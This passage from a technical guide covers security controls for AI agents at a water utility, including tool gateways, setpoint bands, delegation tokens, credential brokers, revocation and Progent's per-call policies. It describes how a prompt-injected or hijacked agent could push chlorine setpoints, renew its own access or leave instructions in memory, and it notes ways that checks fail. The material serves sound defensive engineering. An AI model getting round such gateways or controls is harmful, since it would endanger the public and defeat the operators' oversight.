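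A protocol-aware gateway reads the industrial protocol inside the connection. In Modbus, a common industrial protocol, a request contains a function code and the address of a register, which is a numbered slot in the controller's memory. Code 3 reads registers and code 6 writes one. The gateway can therefore let an agent read every register but write only the one that holds the chlorine setpoint. An ordinary office firewall may be unable to do this, because standard IT security tools are often incompatible with industrial protocols. This rule still lets the agent write any value the register can hold. A Modbus register has 16 bits, so it holds whole numbers from 0 to 65,535. If the controller counts in hundredths of a milligram per litre, the agent could write a setpoint as high as 655.35 milligrams per litre.

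A content guard takes a message apart and checks each field against a definition of what the message may contain. It usually builds a new message from the fields that pass, so nothing hidden in the original crosses the boundary. Numbers are easy to check against a minimum and a maximum, but the agent can still send any value between them. Free text is much harder to check. A guard can limit the length of a work order's description and strip out unusual characters, but "run pump 4 dry to clear the blockage" would pass both checks, and it takes some knowledge of pumps to see that the job could wreck one.

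A data diode limits traffic to one direction without reading the messages. It is typically a fibre-optic link with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so no signal can physically return. Most network connections depend on acknowledgements, so software on each side has to make up for the missing replies. Intelligence agencies point diodes towards the secret network to let data in without letting secrets out, whereas industrial plants point them outwards.

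An agent behind an outward diode can study every reading but cannot send anything back, no matter who controls the agent. It could still mislead someone who reads its reports into entering a bad setpoint by hand. The water utility could use a diode to feed its archive copy, but the diode would not protect the separate path for setpoints.

### A tool gateway outside the model

When an agent uses a tool, the model writes text that names the tool and its arguments, and the scaffolding turns that text into a call to a service. A tool gateway checks these calls much as a content guard checks messages. It accepts only a fixed set of typed requests, in which each named field takes a specified kind of value.

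The water utility's setpoint gateway accepts one kind of request, `request_setpoint(value)`, where `value` is a number with at most two decimal places. The agent cannot name a controller or a register, because the gateway fills those in. If the agent adds a field such as `override: true`, the gateway rejects the whole request.

Checking an argument's type helps only if the type is narrow. The tool `run_command(text)` accepts only text, but the text could contain any instruction, so the type check blocks almost nothing. An agent with twenty narrow tools may have less power than an agent with only `run_command`.

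The gateway has to run outside the agent's own software, because an instruction such as "never request more than 1.6" makes an excessive request less likely but does not prevent it. Anthropic's sandbox for its coding agent, Claude Code, lets a process reach the internet only through a proxy that runs outside the sandbox. The proxy limits which domains the process can connect to, and customers can add their own rules for outgoing traffic.

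James Anderson set out three requirements for this kind of component in a 1972 study for the US Air Force. The component must check every access, the programs it constrains must be unable to tamper with it, and it must be small enough to test thoroughly. The last requirement is a good reason to keep a gateway narrow. Anthropic found that established isolation software held up well in its products, while a proxy it had built itself failed. The utility's engineers also built their own gateway, so they should expect to find mistakes in it.

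*Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) describes a more ambitious design. A separate program, called a "sidecar", runs beside each agent and intercepts all its external actions, including tool calls, file access and messages to other agents. The sidecar gets its policies from a control plane that the agent cannot reach. It sends clear-cut requests to an engine that applies fixed rules, and sends requests that depend on context to a "semantic" engine, which evaluates them using the user's intent, the current task and the agent's recent actions. The semantic engine can allow, deny or modify a request, or refer it to a person.

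Tran and colleagues include the semantic engine because fixed connection rules can block an agent from reaching an unapproved service but can't stop it from sharing too much with an approved one. For example, medical details that are appropriate in a health application do not belong in a restaurant booking. The proposal is a reference design to guide research, and the researchers acknowledge that an attacker may manipulate the context the agent supplies so that the engine authorises something it should refuse.

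The setpoint gateway would have the same weakness if it required the agent to justify its requests. A language model can write a plausible justification for a bad request as easily as for a good one. The gateway should therefore use context only from sources the agent cannot write to, such as the plant's flow meters.

### From 1.0 to either limit

After considering a ceiling of 1.5, the utility's engineers settle on a band from 0.8 to 1.6 milligrams per litre. They also limit each change to 0.1 and allow one change an hour. When a request arrives, the gateway takes these steps:

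1. It verifies that the request comes from the maintenance agent.
2. It checks that the request has one field and that the field contains a number.
3. It checks that the number is from 0.8 to 1.6.
4. It compares the number with the current setpoint, which it reads from the archive copy and never from the agent, and refuses a difference of more than 0.1.
5. It checks that at least an hour has passed since the last accepted change, whoever requested it.
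6. It sends the new setpoint to the supervisory server and records the decision.

Small programming choices can undo these checks. Computers represent results such as zero divided by zero with a value called "not a number", and any test of whether it is larger or smaller than another number comes out false. It therefore gets past a gateway that refuses anything below 0.8 or above 1.6, but not one that accepts only values from 0.8 to 1.6. The gateway should also count in whole hundredths, because binary arithmetic makes 1.1 minus 1.0 slightly more than 0.1, and a limit of 0.1 per step would then block a legitimate change.

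The hourly limit has to apply to the setpoint rather than to each caller. Otherwise, two agents with separate identities could together move it by 0.2 an hour.

Suppose the setpoint is 1.0 and the agent, for whatever reason, pushes it as far and as fast as the gateway allows.

| Hours after the first request | Pushing up | Pushing down |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.3 | Refused |
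| 3 | 1.4 | Refused |
| 4 | 1.5 | Refused |
| 5 | 1.6 | Refused |
| 6 | Refused | Refused |

The agent needs six requests to reach the top and two to reach the bottom. Because the requests are an hour apart, a move that takes *n* requests finishes *n* − 1 hours after the first one, so the agent reaches the top after five hours and the bottom after one.

Only the band determines where the setpoint can end up, and the rate limit just gives people time before it gets there. If the engineers allowed one change every two hours, the climb would take ten hours instead of five, but it would still end at 1.6. If they raised the top of the band to 2.0, the agent could reach 2.0 under any rate limit.

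Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026) lists rate limits among the measures that work by making an attack tedious. Such measures are much less effective against an adversary that can grind through tedious steps, as software can. The utility's rate limit has a better purpose, which is to give operators time to intervene, but they would have less time if the agent were lowering the setpoint than if it were raising it. An alarm on any setpoint 0.2 away from normal would sound an hour after the first request in either case. Operators would then have four hours left if the setpoint were rising, but if it were falling, it would already have reached its lower limit.

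The engineers therefore have to choose a band whose lowest and highest values they could tolerate with nobody watching. They may also want a time limit, because nothing so far prevents the agent from leaving the setpoint at 0.8 for a month. The gateway could restore 1.0 after a day unless an operator confirmed the change. A value inside the band can still be wrong for that day's water.

The band sets a lower limit, which the safety trip does not, but it restricts only the concentration that the controller aims for. If the controller's sensor read half the true level, a setpoint of 1.6 would drive the actual concentration towards 3.2. The utility therefore still needs the trip, which has a separate sensor and would stop dosing at 3.0. The band also has no effect on work orders, which reach the control zone by another path.

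### Should the network or the receiving service enforce the limits?

Security specialists disagree about where to put such checks. Tran and colleagues argue for putting them in the network. They borrow from Ethane, a 2007 design in which a central controller sets policy for a whole company network and simple switches enforce it. Such a policy is effective only if all traffic passes through the enforcement point, just as a check on an agent is effective only if the agent can't bypass it.

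Tran and colleagues also answer an objection based on the end-to-end argument. Jerome Saltzer, David Reed and David Clark argued in 1984 that designers should put a function at the endpoints of a network when only the endpoints can perform it completely. Tran and colleagues reply that the relevant endpoint is the agent, and that an agent that can be manipulated cannot reliably block its own leaks.

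This reply is good for data leaving a company, because an outside recipient has little reason to refuse the data. It is weaker for commands, because the service that receives them is also an endpoint. The water utility owns its supervisory server and can configure it to refuse a request.

Anthropic recommends that the service receiving a request do the main check. Its April 2026 advice, which mainly concerns attackers who use AI to break in, is to give every workload its own cryptographic identity and have each service accept connections only from callers listed in its policy. Anthropic says network segmentation can still reduce the damage from a breach, "but it is a backstop". In *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026), which introduces a guide for companies that deploy agents, Anthropic calls for cryptographic identities and permissions limited to each task.

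According to Pomerium's *Understanding Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Guide* (2026), Anthropic's guide also ranks identity-based isolation first and treats segmentation as a backstop, because an attacker who reaches a network boundary can move through it if the services on the other side accept any caller. Pomerium has a commercial interest in identity-based access, but its account agrees with what Anthropic published in April.

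The two positions are closer than they look. Anthropic ranks coarse segmentation lower, such as a firewall between two large segments, but a sidecar that reads each request is far more selective than that. Anthropic also prefers "network paths that do not exist" to paths that are merely inconvenient, and removing a path is part of network design. Both proposals put enforcement outside the agent, so they differ mainly on which end of the connection should check requests.

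A check beside the agent and a check at the receiving service each have information that the other lacks. The check beside the agent can take account of everything the agent has done, including an email it opened just before requesting more chlorine. But a thief who copies the agent's token and uses it from another machine may avoid that check. The receiving service can apply its limits wherever a request comes from, and can count requests from ten agents together. But it may be unable to determine how a request originated. Anthropic put one of its checks beside the agent because its servers could not distinguish the agent's requests from those of any other client.

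Many plant controllers cannot verify who sent a command, so the network has to keep other machines away from them. CISA and its partners say segmentation is often "the primary line of defense" in OT. Anthropic's ranking of segmentation as a backstop suits a company whose services can all verify a cryptographic identity. For most control systems, segmentation has to come first, at least until operators replace the older equipment.

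The water utility needs the gateway's band as well as both kinds of access control, because neither network rules nor identity checks would stop the request for 2.9. The utility's firewall makes the gateway the only route for setpoints, and its supervisory server accepts them only from the gateway's identity. If someone later opens the wrong firewall port, the agent's host may be able to reach the server, but the server will still reject its setpoints.

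## How should an agent be identified and given credentials?

The water utility's setpoint gateway first checks whether a request comes from the maintenance agent, so the agent needs an identity and a credential that proves it. When the agent works for somebody, the request can carry that person's identity too. Whether the request carries one identity or both affects what the agent may do and whether investigators can later tell the agent's actions from a person's.

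### Whose identity should the agent use?

In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, rules out letting an agent use a person's login. This is the simplest arrangement, but it makes the agent's actions indistinguishable from the person's and gives the agent access to everything the person can reach.

Thakker would always give the agent its own identity. If the agent does a job for the business, such as sorting support tickets, it needs only that identity and the permissions for the job. If it does a task for one person, each request should also carry that person's identity, and the agent should be able to do only what both it and the person are allowed to do.

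The maintenance agent would have different permissions when working for a process engineer and for a technician.

| Permission | Agent | Engineer | Technician | Agent for engineer | Agent for technician |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the archive copy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Write work orders | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Request setpoint changes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Change alarm limits | No | Yes | No | No | No |
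| Close work orders | No | No | Yes | No | No |

The agent could have changed the alarm limits if it had used the engineer's login, and it could have requested a setpoint change on a technician's instruction if it had used only its own identity. Limiting the agent to actions that both it and the person instructing it are permitted to take prevents both.

It also has a loophole if the agent may request setpoint changes in its own name. The agent can then get around the technician's missing permission by leaving the technician's identity off the request. The utility's gateway therefore refuses any setpoint request that does not also identify an engineer. Routine work orders can still go out under the agent's identity alone, because they are part of its job for the business.

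The intersection gives no protection when the person has the permission. If a malicious email steers the agent while it is working for an engineer, a request for more chlorine is allowed because the agent and the engineer both have permission to make it.

### A delegated request, step by step

OAuth 2.0 is a widely used framework that lets a program act for someone at another service without knowing that person's password. An authorization server issues tokens, and the receiving service checks them. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines how a program can trade one token for another. It distinguishes impersonation from delegation, in which a program acts with authority granted by someone else, within limits that can be recorded and checked.

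An impersonation token identifies only the person. It can be limited to one purpose or a few minutes, which makes it safer than a borrowed password, but the receiving service cannot tell that an agent is using it. A delegation token identifies both the person and the agent. The water utility could use delegation for a setpoint request as follows:

1. The engineer signs in at the start of an eight-hour shift and authorises the agent to act. The authorization server issues a subject token that identifies the engineer. A field called `may_act` identifies the agent as someone who may act for the engineer.
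2. The agent sends the server this subject token and an actor token that proves its own identity. It asks for permission to request setpoint changes at the gateway.
3. The server validates both tokens and checks that the agent matches the `may_act` field. It then checks that the engineer and the agent both have the permission, and issues a new token.
4. The agent sends the new token to the gateway along with its request. The gateway checks the token before it looks at the requested chlorine value.

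The new token has these main fields.

| Field | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| `sub` (subject) | The engineer | Identifies whose authority the agent is using |
| `act` (actor) | The maintenance agent | Identifies who is making the request |
| `aud` (audience) | The setpoint gateway | Limits where the token is valid |
| `scope` | `setpoint.request` | Limits what the token permits |
| `exp` (expiry) | 15 minutes after issue | Limits how long the token works |

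A thief could not use this token to create work orders, because the work-order service is not in its audience.

RFC 8693 leaves several choices to the operator. The actor token is optional, and a programmer who leaves it out gets an impersonation token instead of a delegation token, so the record doesn't show the agent. The standard also doesn't require the server to grant only the permissions that both the person and the agent have. In its delegation example, the new token has the same scope as the person's token. The utility therefore has to configure its server to check both sets of permissions.

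The server should also authenticate the program that asks for an exchange. Jones and colleagues warn that otherwise anyone who holds a stolen token can trade it for other tokens.

Requesting several scopes for several services in one token exchange can create unwanted permissions, because every requested scope applies at every requested service. If an agent needs only to read the archive and write work orders, but requests `read` and `write` for both services in one token, it receives four permissions, including permission to write to the archive. Requesting a separate token for each service, with only the scope needed there, avoids this.

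### Permissions with numbers in them

A scope such as `setpoint.request` contains no number, so it cannot limit the value that the agent requests. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, provide a more detailed alternative. Their standard, RFC 9396, adds a field called `authorization_details`, which can hold structured permissions. For the water utility, it might contain:

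```
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "setpoint_change",
  "actions": ["request"],
  "maximum": 1.2
}]
```

The gateway would then refuse a value of 1.3 from the holder of this token, even though its general limit is 1.6. But the token's limit helps only if the engineer or the server's policy sets it, because a hijacked agent that could choose its own maximum would ask for 1.6.

Both sides also have to agree on what the fields mean. RFC 9396 does not define a way for programs to discover this, so developers have to arrange it separately (Zehavi, 2026). Zehavi's draft, *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*, would let a program look up the permission types and would standardise the error it receives when its permissions are not detailed enough.

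### Tying a token to a key or a machine

Anyone with a copy of a bearer token can use it, but a key-bound token also requires proof that the sender holds a particular private key. The agent creates a key pair, and the server ties the token to the public key. For each request, the agent signs a short statement with the private key, and the gateway verifies the signature. A thief who copies only the token cannot produce that signature.

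*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) recommends ways to do this with existing standards. In one, the signed statement contains its intended recipient, an expiry time and a unique number that lets the gateway reject a statement it has already received. In another, the signature covers parts of the request itself, including a digest of its content. The setpoint gateway also needs this protection, because without it someone on the network path could change a setpoint from 1.1 to 1.6 without invalidating the proof.

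The agent could instead prove its identity when it opens an encrypted connection, using mutual TLS. This is simpler, but a proxy between the agent and the gateway may end the agent's connection and open a new one to the gateway. The gateway would then receive the proxy's certificate instead of the agent's. Signed requests suit a DMZ better because intermediaries are common there.

Key binding achieves little if the private key is in a file next to the token, because a thief can copy both. A security chip can keep the key from leaving the machine, so a copied token is useless elsewhere. But anyone who controls the agent on that machine can still use the chip to sign requests.

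A new agent also needs a first credential. Giving it a permanent password would recreate the problem that short-lived tokens are meant to solve. Kasselman and colleagues describe systems in which the platform that starts the agent supplies evidence about the agent's software and machine. A provisioning service checks this evidence and issues a short-lived credential. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, add that this first credential should establish only which software is running, and that the agent should receive authority to act only after a server has evaluated the user, the policy and the proposed request.

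An operator also has to decide what counts as the same agent. Kasselman and colleagues require each agent to have exactly one identifier, which stays the same so that permissions and logs can refer to it. Benkovich and Valkov (2026) describe Agyn, an agent platform that creates a separate certificate for every running instance and deletes it when the instance stops. The water utility could use a stable identifier for permissions and record the instance in its logs.

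Neither identifier shows whether a supplier has changed the model behind the agent. Surapani and colleagues treat a change of model or prompt as a reason to revoke an agent's credentials, and say that adding tools should require new approval. This is sensible for a water plant, because the engineers approved the agent based on how it behaved with the old model and tools.

### Capability tokens for sub-agents

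Agents sometimes give part of a task to another agent, called a sub-agent. Under RFC 8693, the maintenance agent's sub-agent would need a new token. The token would still name the engineer as its subject, with the sub-agent as the current actor and the maintenance agent as an earlier actor. This record of actors helps investigators, but RFC 8693 requires services to ignore earlier actors when deciding whether to allow a request. The authorization server therefore has to narrow the permissions when it issues the token.

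A capability token carries the authority to do particular things, and an agent holding one can itself narrow those permissions before passing the token on. Macaroons, a well-known kind that Arnar Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, use a keyed hash function *H*. It computes a short code from a key and some text, and nobody can work backwards from the code to the key.

Suppose the setpoint gateway has a secret key *K* and issues a macaroon with the identifier *id*. The gateway limits the value to 1.2, which is restriction *c*₁. The maintenance agent then adds an expiry time of 15:00, restriction *c*₂, before giving the macaroon to its sub-agent. The codes are

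*s*₀ = *H*(*K*, *id*)

*s*₁ = *H*(*s*₀, *c*₁)

*s*₂ = *H*(*s*₁, *c*₂).

The sub-agent receives the identifier, both restrictions and *s*₂. It can add a third restriction by using *s*₂ as the next key. It cannot remove the expiry time, because that would require *s*₁, which the agent kept. Adding "value at most 1.6" has no effect, because the limit of 1.2 still applies. The gateway uses *K* to recompute the codes and accepts the request only if they match and every restriction holds.

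An agent can add restrictions to a macaroon before passing it to a sub-agent, without contacting a server, which suits short tasks with many sub-agents. However, no central server has a record of which sub-agents received one. A plain macaroon is also a bearer token, so anyone who obtains it can use it, and nothing forces an agent to restrict it before passing it on. Surapani and colleagues note that the service verifying the restrictions must be able to interpret them. They also describe newer tokens that combine these restrictions with an agent's identity and a record of each delegation, but they regard these tokens as early proposals.

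Restricting individual tokens does not limit the total number of changes either, so the gateway still needs its shared hourly limit when several sub-agents can request them.

### The state of the standards

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet, has approved RFC 8693 and RFC 9396 as Proposed Standards, but its work specifically on AI agents is still in draft. The IETF's working group on workload identity, WIMSE, has adopted the proposal by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with a draft of its own. Adoption means that the group will develop the text, but the IETF has not approved it. The proposal mainly explains how to combine existing protocols and adds no new protocol.

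Several other drafts address gaps between those protocols. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) observes that existing specifications have no consistent way to represent delegated actors across token types, or to classify what kind of entity an actor is. A service may therefore be unable to tell from a token whether the actor is an AI agent or an ordinary program. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines several OAuth extensions to cover delegation chains and evidence of user consent. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, so these drafts are better evidence of the problems engineers see than of the solutions they will agree on.

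Kasselman and colleagues take the Shared Signals Framework from the OpenID Foundation, which writes standards for online identity. The framework lets one system notify another about security events, such as a disabled account. It is useful for agents but was not designed specifically for them.

NIST is at an earlier stage. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the concept paper by Booth and colleagues drew more than 600 formal responses. The NCCoE has released a summary of them and plans to use the feedback to develop a draft project description. Since there is no finished NIST guide on agent identity, an operator buying an agent today can instead ask whether the product supports delegation tokens and key binding.

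### Credential brokers

A credential broker holds credentials for an agent. The agent sends the broker a request without a credential, and the broker attaches one if it approves the request. Kasselman and colleagues say that the language model must never have access to credentials, because prompt injection could make it disclose them. The agent's ordinary software might still hold a token without showing it to the model. But if the model can run commands on the same machine, it may be able to read the token from a file or memory, so a separate broker is safer.

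Benkovich and Valkov use a related method on *Agyn*, a platform their company develops. The platform gives a secret only to the container (an isolated software environment) running the tool that needs it. The model's software runs in a separate container with its own files and processes. Benkovich and Valkov claim that even a compromised model cannot leak credentials, but their evaluation compares the features of competing platforms and does not report testing the design against attacks. The model can also still call the tool that uses the secret.

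Thakker told Help Net Security that when a service accepts only a static key (a fixed secret with no built-in expiry), a broker is the only way to keep the key from the agent. Suppose the utility's work-order service accepts only such a key, which permits creating, editing and deleting work orders. Without a broker, the agent holds the key and can do all three. It can still do all three through a broker that attaches the key to any request, even though it never sees the key. To prevent the agent from editing and deleting work orders, the broker must have a rule that allows only requests to create them.

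Such a permissive broker is a confused deputy. Thakker describes other mistakes that weaken brokers. If several agents share one credential behind the broker, nobody can tell from the service's logs which agent made a request. If the broker forwards an agent's own token to other services, an attacker could steal the token from any of them. An attacker who compromises the agent may also compromise a vault on the same machine. The utility should therefore run the broker on a separate machine. For each request, the broker should identify the agent, check the destination and operation, and then attach a short-lived credential if the service supports one.

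A broker also concentrates risk, since an attacker who takes it over may gain the authority of every agent that depends on it. The broker needs at least as much protection as the most powerful credential it holds.

### How long should a token last?

A shorter lifetime limits how long a stolen copy remains useful. A key that lasts 90 days is valid for 129,600 minutes. A copy stolen at the start could therefore work for up to 8,640 times as long as a copy of a 15-minute token:

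90 × 24 × 60 ÷ 15 = 8,640.

The harm from a stolen token depends on what a thief can do before it expires, so a 15-minute token is not 8,640 times safer than a 90-day one, even though its lifetime is 8,640 times shorter. The setpoint gateway accepts one change an hour, so a thief could make at most one change in 15 minutes but about 2,160 in 90 days. The work-order service has no such limit, so 15 minutes may be enough to submit hundreds of harmful orders.

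The comparison also assumes that the thief has only the token. A hijacked agent that can renew its token keeps its access for as long as it runs. If it renews every 15 minutes, 8,640 consecutive tokens give it the same 90 days of access as the long-lived key.

It can be hard to notice that a design lets an agent renew its access. Many systems issue a refresh token, which a program uses to get new access tokens. Thakker warns that a refresh token in the agent's environment is "a long-lived secret by another name". Jones and colleagues say that a token exchange will typically not issue one, but the agent may not need one. Exchanging the engineer's eight-hour subject token for a 15-minute gateway token does not normally invalidate the subject token, so the agent could repeat the exchange and obtain 32 consecutive gateway tokens during the shift. In general, the operator has to look for the longest-lived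 credential that the agent can use to obtain others.

The water utility can shorten that credential's lifetime or require the engineer to approve each new job. Kasselman and colleagues recommend checking the agent's software and environment at every renewal. An agent that is obeying a malicious email can still pass this check, as it can with any attestation.

If an agent's credentials have very short lifetimes, it stops working soon after the authorization server fails. That is acceptable for a maintenance agent, since the dosing controller can continue at its last setpoint. Equipment that the plant needs from minute to minute should not depend on a server in this way. Partly for this reason, CISA and its partners prefer digital signatures to full encryption for many OT messages. Signed messages can still be read after a certificate expires, so operations need not halt.

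### Why IT and OT need separate identity systems

The utility's separate network zones would offer much less protection if a single identity system controlled access to all of them. An attacker who took over that system could create an administrator account for the supervisory server. The server would accept the account as legitimate, so the attacker would then need only a permitted route to the server.

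CISA and its partners advise operators, "Do not directly connect IT and OT ICAM systems" (ICAM is identity, credential and access management). If the OT side uses Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts, the agencies want it entirely separate, ideally in its own forest or domain, which are Microsoft's terms for administrative divisions. They warn that attackers such as Volt Typhoon steal Active Directory credentials from IT networks and can use shared domains or credentials to move into OT.

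This advice limits how far token exchange should go. Jones and colleagues designed token exchange partly for use across security domains. An OT authorization server could accept the engineer's enterprise token and issue an OT token, but then anyone who controlled the enterprise server could obtain OT tokens in any engineer's name.

The water utility instead ends the chain at the setpoint gateway. The enterprise identity system holds the agent's identity and the engineers' office accounts. The gateway verifies the enterprise token and applies its limits. It then sends the supervisory server a new request under its own identity, which comes from the OT identity system. The supervisory server never accepts enterprise tokens.

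An attacker who controlled the enterprise identity system could still forge a setpoint request from the agent on behalf of any engineer. But the gateway would keep the setpoint between 0.8 and 1.6, as it does for the real agent. This protection works only if the accounts that configure the gateway are also in the OT identity system. Otherwise the attacker could log in as an administrator and change the limits. The work-order service needs the same separation, though its limits on what jobs can do are much weaker.

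This requires each engineer to have two accounts, and the utility has to close both when someone leaves. Accounts on some OT equipment are harder to manage because operators share them. CISA and its partners suggest storing shared credentials in a vault, which makes it easier to change them and eventually to replace the shared accounts with individual ones.

The agencies also consider it essential that operators have a documented emergency route into OT systems when normal identity checks fail, possibly through "break-glass" accounts that are short-lived and strictly audited. An agent should have no access to these accounts, or to a broker that can use them, because they exist to bypass normal restrictions.

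### Revoking access

If an operator suspects that an agent is misbehaving, disabling its identity stops the authorization server from issuing new tokens but does not necessarily invalidate the ones the agent already has. A gateway that checks only signatures and expiry times will keep accepting a 15-minute token until the token expires.

The gateway could check every request with the authorization server, so that revocation takes effect at once. It would then have to refuse the agent whenever the server was unreachable, which is acceptable for the utility because the plant can run without the agent. Alternatively, the authorization server could notify the gateway of a revocation through something like the Shared Signals Framework. Blocking the agent's identity at the gateway is even simpler and makes a good backup.

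Revoking the engineer's token may not revoke the tokens that the agent obtained with it. Token exchange under RFC 8693 does not tightly link the old and new tokens, and passing on a revocation requires a separate mechanism. Without one, if the engineer leaves the company, the utility has to find and revoke the derived tokens or wait for them to expire. The same applies to tokens that sub-agents obtain.

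Revocation also has no effect on requests that services have already accepted. The setpoint stays where the agent left it, and work orders in the job queue will still run. The operators have to disable the agent, review the queue and restore the setpoint.

The agent may have made changes that affect its next session. For example, Thakker describes an attacker who makes an agent write an instruction into its memory or a shared configuration file. If the utility issues new credentials and restarts the agent without removing the instruction, it can affect the agent again. Surapani and colleagues distinguish suspended identities from retired ones and keep records for both. Suspending an identity gives the utility time to remove such changes before deciding whether the agent should work again.

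### Recording both the agent and the person

For each setpoint request, the gateway should log the engineer, the agent, the job, the old and new values, and the decision. Investigators need both identities to tell whether a person or an agent sent the request and, if it was an agent, whose authority it was using.

Separate identity systems make changes harder to trace, because the supervisory server receives its setpoints from the gateway and has no token from the engineer or the agent. The gateway can number each accepted request and send that number with the new value. If the supervisory server records the number, investigators can match its log with the gateway's. The work-order service should do the same for jobs, which may run hours after the agent submits them.

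The agent must not be able to edit these records. CISA and its partners recommend sending logs of privileged sessions out of the OT network to storage that has no control path back into that network. The utility should also deny the agent access to the system that stores the logs.

Even a complete log can mislead, because the token identifies the engineer who authorised the agent at the start of the shift, perhaps hours before an outsider's email caused the request. The log would show that the agent used the engineer's authority, but not that the engineer wanted more chlorine. If the utility intends to hold engineers responsible for individual changes, it needs to ask them to approve each value and record that approval separately.

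## Can permissions be limited to the task without stopping the work?

The water utility's maintenance agent has permission to write work orders and request setpoint changes throughout a shift, although many of its tasks require neither. Removing the permissions a task does not need would reduce the harm a mistaken or hijacked agent could do. But an agent that lacks a permission it needs cannot finish the task, which gives its operator a reason to grant more.

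### Least privilege since 1975

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege, under which every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires, mainly to limit the damage from accidents and errors. They also wanted protection to be easy enough that people would routinely apply it correctly. These aims can conflict when narrow permissions keep interrupting people's work, because people then look for ways around them.

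Organisations often fail to achieve least privilege even with ordinary software. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a study of 447,000 automated jobs on the code-hosting site GitHub, 99.8% of which had more privileges than they needed.

Agents make the principle harder to apply because whoever sets an agent's permissions doesn't yet know what steps it will take. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares agents with phone apps. An app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions in advance and a reviewer can check the list against the code. An agent has no fixed code to review, and its purpose is whatever the user has just typed.

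In one example, a user asks a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The narrowest policy lets the agent open that issue, write in its comment box and do nothing else. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent no longer needs to write. The operator could erase the agent's memory and start again with a new policy, which is secure but loses useful context. If the agent keeps its memory, the new policy has to be worked out when that memory may already contain text from outsiders.

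### Where permissions can be cut

Surapani and colleagues argue that the decision to authorise an agent should be made when it calls a tool, because whoever issues a broad credential at the start cannot anticipate each action. An operator can also limit what happens before and after the call. Suppose an engineer asks the water utility's agent to test pump 4 and report the result.

| What the operator limits | Limit for this task | What could still go wrong |
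|---|---|---|
| Tools the agent can see | Archive and work orders only | The agent deletes other people's work orders |
| Calls it may make | Create work orders, but not edit or delete them | It orders a harmful job on another pump |
| Arguments in a call | One test, on pump 4 | It runs the test at a bad time |
| Data that comes back | Pump 4's readings only | It misreads them |
| Authority passed to a sub-agent | Read those readings, order nothing | The sub-agent reports them wrongly |

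Hiding tools from an agent is a simple but coarse way to limit its permissions. AgenTRIM, which Roy Betser and colleagues proposed in 2026, restricts the tools an agent sees at each step. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) tested a simpler filter that chose the tools before the agent started. Because the filter ignored the arguments passed to each tool, it either removed a tool that the task needed or left it fully available to an attacker.

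Limiting the data returned to an agent reduces both what it can leak and what an outsider can tell it. Tokens such as macaroons can give sub-agents reduced permissions.

Limits on a tool's arguments work only if the arguments indicate what the action will do. Some agents operate a screen by clicking and typing, and restricting where they click does little to restrict what the click does. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a project that applies its rules to the web requests that the clicks produce. The water utility avoids the problem by giving its agent tools with typed arguments instead of an operator's screen.

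### Progent: rules for each call

Progent, the system that Shi and colleagues developed, sits between an agent and its tools. Its policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids calls to one tool under stated conditions. A rule for the water utility might allow `request_setpoint` when the value is from 1.0 to 1.2. When the agent makes a call, Progent takes these steps:

1. It finds the rules for that tool.
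2. It applies the "forbid" rules first and blocks the call if one matches.
3. It allows the call if an "allow" rule matches.
4. It blocks everything else and, by default, returns an explanation so that the agent can try another way.

This check doesn't use a language model, so the same call under the same policy always gets the same answer. However, a model drafts the policy's initial rules from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read anything from outside.

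Those rules may be too narrow. Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email. The agent does not know it will need to post a message on Slack, a workplace chat service, until it opens the email. Progent's model can then propose new rules, but an attacker may have written part of what it has just read.

Progent therefore compares the old and new policies with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical conditions can hold together. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, the new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only if

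*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

A rule change needs approval if it would allow anything the current rule doesn't. If the current rule allows setpoints from 1.0 to 1.2, a change to 1.0–1.1 takes effect at once. A change to 1.1–1.3 needs approval, even though the range is no wider, because it adds values above 1.2.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, travel and office tasks while attackers plant instructions in the data they read. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, and approved every expansion of the policy automatically to imitate a careless user. The attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. The initial policy alone reduced it to 2.5%, and human review of the initial policy and every expansion reduced it to zero. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues report that the agents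 completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. Progent's overhead includes extra model calls to write and update the policies.

The fall is so large partly because attacks on GPT-4o often succeeded without Progent. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it. Progent also cannot stop an attack that uses only the calls a task needs, such as one that gets an agent to choose the attacker's product from several valid options.

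### CaMeL: a plan made before reading

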